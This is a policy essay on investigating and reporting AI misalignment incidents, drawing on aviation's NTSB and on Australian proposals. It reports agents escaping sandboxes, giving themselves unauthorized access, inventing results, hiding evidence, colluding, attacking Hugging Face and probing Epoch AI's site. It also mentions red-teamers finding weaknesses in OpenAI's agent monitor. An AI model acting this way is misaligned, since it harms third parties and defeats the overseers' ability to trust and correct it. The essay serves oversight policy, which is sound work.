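*How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which METR published on 28 July 2026, proposes a way to find out why an incident happened, rather than only report it to a regulator. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Companies would log every case of agents acting against people's intentions and select the worst for deep investigation. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations.

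The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions an independent investigation should answer. Some concern the behaviour: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. The rest concern causes: whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

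The researchers would need a great deal of access. They would have to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes with an automated classifier. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which a developer retrains a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Anthropic did something like the reverse when it trained a model on 80 flawed tasks and found that it became more willing to attack. Removing data is a better test of what caused a particular incident, but retraining a frontier model is expensive, so investigators would probably have to rely on smaller models or partial retraining.

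METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and it suggests a narrower inquiry first to establish the basic facts. This seems sensible, since Anthropic withdrew most of its first explanation of its own incidents within weeks.

A bad action also doesn't prove that a model has bad aims. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on what it terms "model forensics", argues that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. The right remedy depends on the explanation. If a model files real visa forms because its practice site failed to load, a developer can fix the site, but if training has taught it to finish tasks regardless of the consequences, the problem will recur elsewhere even after the site is fixed.

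METR bases its case for these inquiries partly on its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents include sandbox escapes, agents giving themselves unauthorized access, invented results, and attempts to hide evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information for the report.

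The total is a poor measure of how common such behaviour is, because it depends on how hard each company had looked, what each shared and how METR defined "deliberately". By September the companies were sorting through tens of thousands of episodes, many of which may turn out to be trivial. The 44 cases still show that the problem affected more than one developer, and that the companies had evidence of it two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

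METR's staff arrived at OpenAI the day after METR published its proposal, but they got much less than it asks for. They could not run the research model, and the training that produced the behaviour was out of scope. GovAI wants the law to require such investigations because METR has no power to start one.

### Accident investigation in aviation

The usual model for such a law is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates aviation accidents. In an article quoted by the news site Common Dreams, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena call for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony about serious AI incidents, employ its own experts and work with organisations like METR. They point out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that, as far as they knew, everyone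 who examined OpenAI's conduct did so with its consent. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published the same month, also argues that the attack showed a need for stronger information-sharing requirements.

The NTSB also investigates accidents in which no one dies. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and everyone survived. The board found that Boeing's factory had delivered the aircraft without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Under a rule like California's, which mostly requires a death or injury, a similar failure with no one hurt might never have reached an investigator.

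Several features make the board effective. It can issue subpoenas, and because it does not regulate airlines, it can criticise the FAA without having past decisions of its own to defend. It determines the probable cause of an accident but imposes no penalties, and courts cannot admit its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department.

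An AI board would start without most of what the NTSB relies on. Aircraft carry standard recorders, and wreckage generally stays where it fell, while a developer can alter or delete a model in minutes. Metallurgists agree on how to determine why a bolt failed, but nobody has a comparably reliable method for explaining a model's behavior. Many of the people who could develop one work for the companies the board would investigate.

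Aviation investigation is less independent of industry than it first appears. The NTSB also relies on the companies involved. It appoints the manufacturer and the airline as "parties" to an investigation, and their engineers help to collect and interpret the facts. Under the rules that protect its independence, the board sets the scope, excludes lawyers and insurers, reaches its conclusions without the parties and decides what to publish.

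AI investigators seldom have those rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks for METR. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR expects better terms in future. Investigators who depend on a company's consent can also produce unwelcome findings. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

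An investigation that depends on the company's cooperation can still be useful, but a system built on such investigations is unreliable. The developers with the most to hide can decline, and outsiders can't tell whether a published report is mild because there was little to find or because the investigators hoped to be invited back. A legal right of entry for serious cases would remove much of that doubt, even if the same people from METR did the work. In September, Painter told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). They are unlikely to get those facts consistently while each company decides whom to let in.

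GovAI would require an investigation only if an event is "sufficiently serious", a term that has to be defined. Harm alone is a poor test, for the same reasons that severity ratings of the Hugging Face attack differed so much. A better trigger would be any case in which agents enter a third party's systems without permission, or any near miss in which several safeguards fail at once. This would probably have led to about a dozen investigations in 2026, which a small agency could manage.

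### Keeping the evidence

The Alaska Airlines case also shows how missing evidence can limit an investigation. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the flight because nobody switched it off in time. Boeing could not produce any record of the factory work in which its staff had removed the panel.

AI developers face the same problem with shorter notice. GovAI recommends that the law specify what they must keep, and others have drafted lists. According to TinyFish, a proposal called SAFE, backed by more than 120 organisations, lists nine kinds of evidence to preserve after a reportable event, including prompts, records of the agent's actions and tool use, its identity and permissions, and any human approvals. TinyFish warns that such a list also determines which events officials can see, because an event that leaves none of the listed evidence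 may never count as an incident.

A duty to keep records that begins after a reportable event comes too late if the developer takes seven months to notice the event. The law therefore also needs a minimum period for keeping ordinary records. This requirement should start with test runs in which developers have reduced a model's safeguards. These runs carry the greatest risk and contain little or no customer data, so keeping their records for two years would require some storage but barely affect privacy.

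Developers would also have to preserve the exact version of the model, since METR's approach depends on rerunning it. Preserving it goes against the instinct to delete a model that has just attacked someone, and thieves could steal the stored copy. Locking the model away, as OpenAI did, is better than deleting it, provided that investigators can eventually use it.

Logs help only if agents can't edit them. In October, METR argued that because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should treat the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure. Attribution also depends on these records. GovAI recommends making attribution more reliable, which would let a victim match an attack to a developer in hours instead of having to wait for a coincidence, as Hugging Face did.

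### Safe harbour without immunity

A safe harbour rule protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested one in 2024 because developers hesitate to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure. GovAI now recommends piloting one.

Denmark's experience is evidence that such protection encourages reporting. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report incidents but let them do so confidentially and without punishment. They filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Part of the increase came from the law's wider list of events to report, but even reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The Danish scheme also shows that reporting can be both mandatory and protected.

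Protecting companies that report near misses could let them escape responsibility for reckless testing by filing a form. Aviation avoids this by keeping the protection narrow. The FAA can still record that a pilot broke a rule, and it gives no protection for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The Danish law also excluded sabotage and accidents. An equivalent for AI could stop a regulator from using a company's promptly filed report to fine it, but still let the regulator act on evidence from other sources. A company would lose the protection if it reported late, left out important facts or ignored an earlier warning.

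Waiving fines for developers that report near misses would probably not change a large developer's behaviour. A pilot who reports avoids losing the right to work, whereas a developer in California would avoid a fine of at most $1 million, which matters little to a company with revenue in the billions. Such companies fear lawsuits, prosecution and embarrassment, but protecting them from lawsuits would come at their victims' expense. A compromise would keep the report out of court but let victims obtain the underlying logs and use them to sue, roughly as happens after a plane crash.

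Another IAPS proposal would have developers pay a deposit before joining the reporting scheme and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. A large enough deposit would give companies a financial reason to report without changing their liability.

### Fixing the fault and warning others

GovAI's last recommendation would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and someone to check that they have fixed it. The plan should name the cause, the repair and a date, and the check should repeat the conditions that produced the incident. Checking OpenAI's July repair this way would have meant giving the same model the same impossible tasks again in a closed environment, and the repair would probably have failed the check.

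Sharing the lessons is the part most likely to prevent harm elsewhere, as the two flights near Dulles showed. A reasonable objection is that criminals can learn how to break in from a detailed report. Security researchers have handled this for decades by privately warning the software's maker and publishing later, often after 90 days. OpenAI followed the first half of this practice when it told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's server software.

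Much of the useful information about AI incidents is safe to share. Other developers could have learned in early July that agents given unsolvable tasks look for ways out and leave each other messages, and this would not have helped hackers. Regulators could circulate findings about behaviour within days and withhold details of the technical route until someone had closed it.

A central store of unpublished flaws would still attract thieves. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached. A government archive of AI failures would be a far more attractive target, so it should hold as few working details as possible, and only for as long as they are needed.

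### Open models, small firms and everyone else

Most of these proposals address a few large developers. Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that this leaves out much of the risk. New York's RAISE Act applies to models trained with enormous computing power, but the danger an agent poses also depends on how much it can do alone, where it is deployed and what tools it has. They would base the duty on those factors.

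The wide use of AI agents supports proposals for near-miss reporting and independent investigation. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly passed four million users. When something goes wrong with an open-weight model that a business runs itself, the business and its suppliers are often the only ones who could report it.

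Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes a small near miss. In October 2026, agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, an outside company, probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff on three occasions, but reached no private data. A reporting duty limited to frontier developers could easily have failed to cover the incident, because the company running the evaluation would not have had to report it. Epoch AI, the affected party, published an account itself.

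Extending the duty so widely could be hard on small firms. A ten-person company that sells a booking agent may not have the lawyers or the overnight security team that a large developer has. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and common standards for what a report contains. A one-page online form, with no penalty for a small company's honest mistake, would remove most of the burden. Small firms could also have a lighter duty, reporting only when their agent enters or damages someone else's system, and they wouldn't have to investigate causes they aren't equipped to find. California already does something similar, since every frontier developer must report but only the large ones face fines.

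Small firms need to keep some records, and this may be the larger burden. An agent that can spend money or change other people's data should probably have a log even without a reporting law.

Simpler forms won't solve two problems with the lab's proposal. Nobody can supervise hundreds of thousands of tools, and people who use an agent for crime won't report themselves. The proposal is more convincing for hosting companies and firms that build agents, because they have many customers and can see faults recur. Tsipursky, in an opinion piece proposing a near-miss register for Australia, suggests starting with government agencies and high-impact systems, testing a common template and expanding later. That order would show the volume of reports before the duty extends to small businesses.

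### Australia's planned duty

Australia may become the first country to require reports of misaligned behaviour as such. In a September 2026 consultation on national standards, its government raised the idea of making companies report "rogue AI" incidents. Writing in a journalist's newsletter, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, cmwlsn (2026) welcomed the inclusion of frontier safety, which experts had wanted for some time. The government also ordered a rapid review in September of the OpenAI agent that had got into Medicare's statistics portal in June.

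The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that includes misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Accepting this recommendation commits the government only to considering such reporting. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further the same day by promising compulsory breach reporting, independent checks of frontier models and a new regulator.

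According to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, Australia's proposed rules would apply to companies that develop and operate frontier models in the country, and would require security controls throughout development and deployment. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027 and says the government has not specified the penalties.

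If Parliament follows the review's wording, a company would have to report an agent's misaligned behaviour even if it caused no measurable damage. The Medicare case would qualify, and so would Anthropic's visa applications if they had gone to an Australian website. This requirement fits GovAI's first recommendation well. The plans are weaker on learning from incidents. They include independent checks of models, which are not the same as independent investigations of incidents. The government also released the review's recommendations without its findings, so other countries and developers can't see what went wrong at the portal.

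Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that the government is also considering making it a crime for an AI company not to take sensible precautions against its models doing harm. The threat of prosecution might make companies test more carefully, but it would also give them a strong reason to disclose as little as possible, because prosecutors could use a frank report of an escaped agent as evidence against them. Parliament could weaken that incentive by barring prosecutors from using reports that companies make promptly and by making it a crime to conceal an incident.
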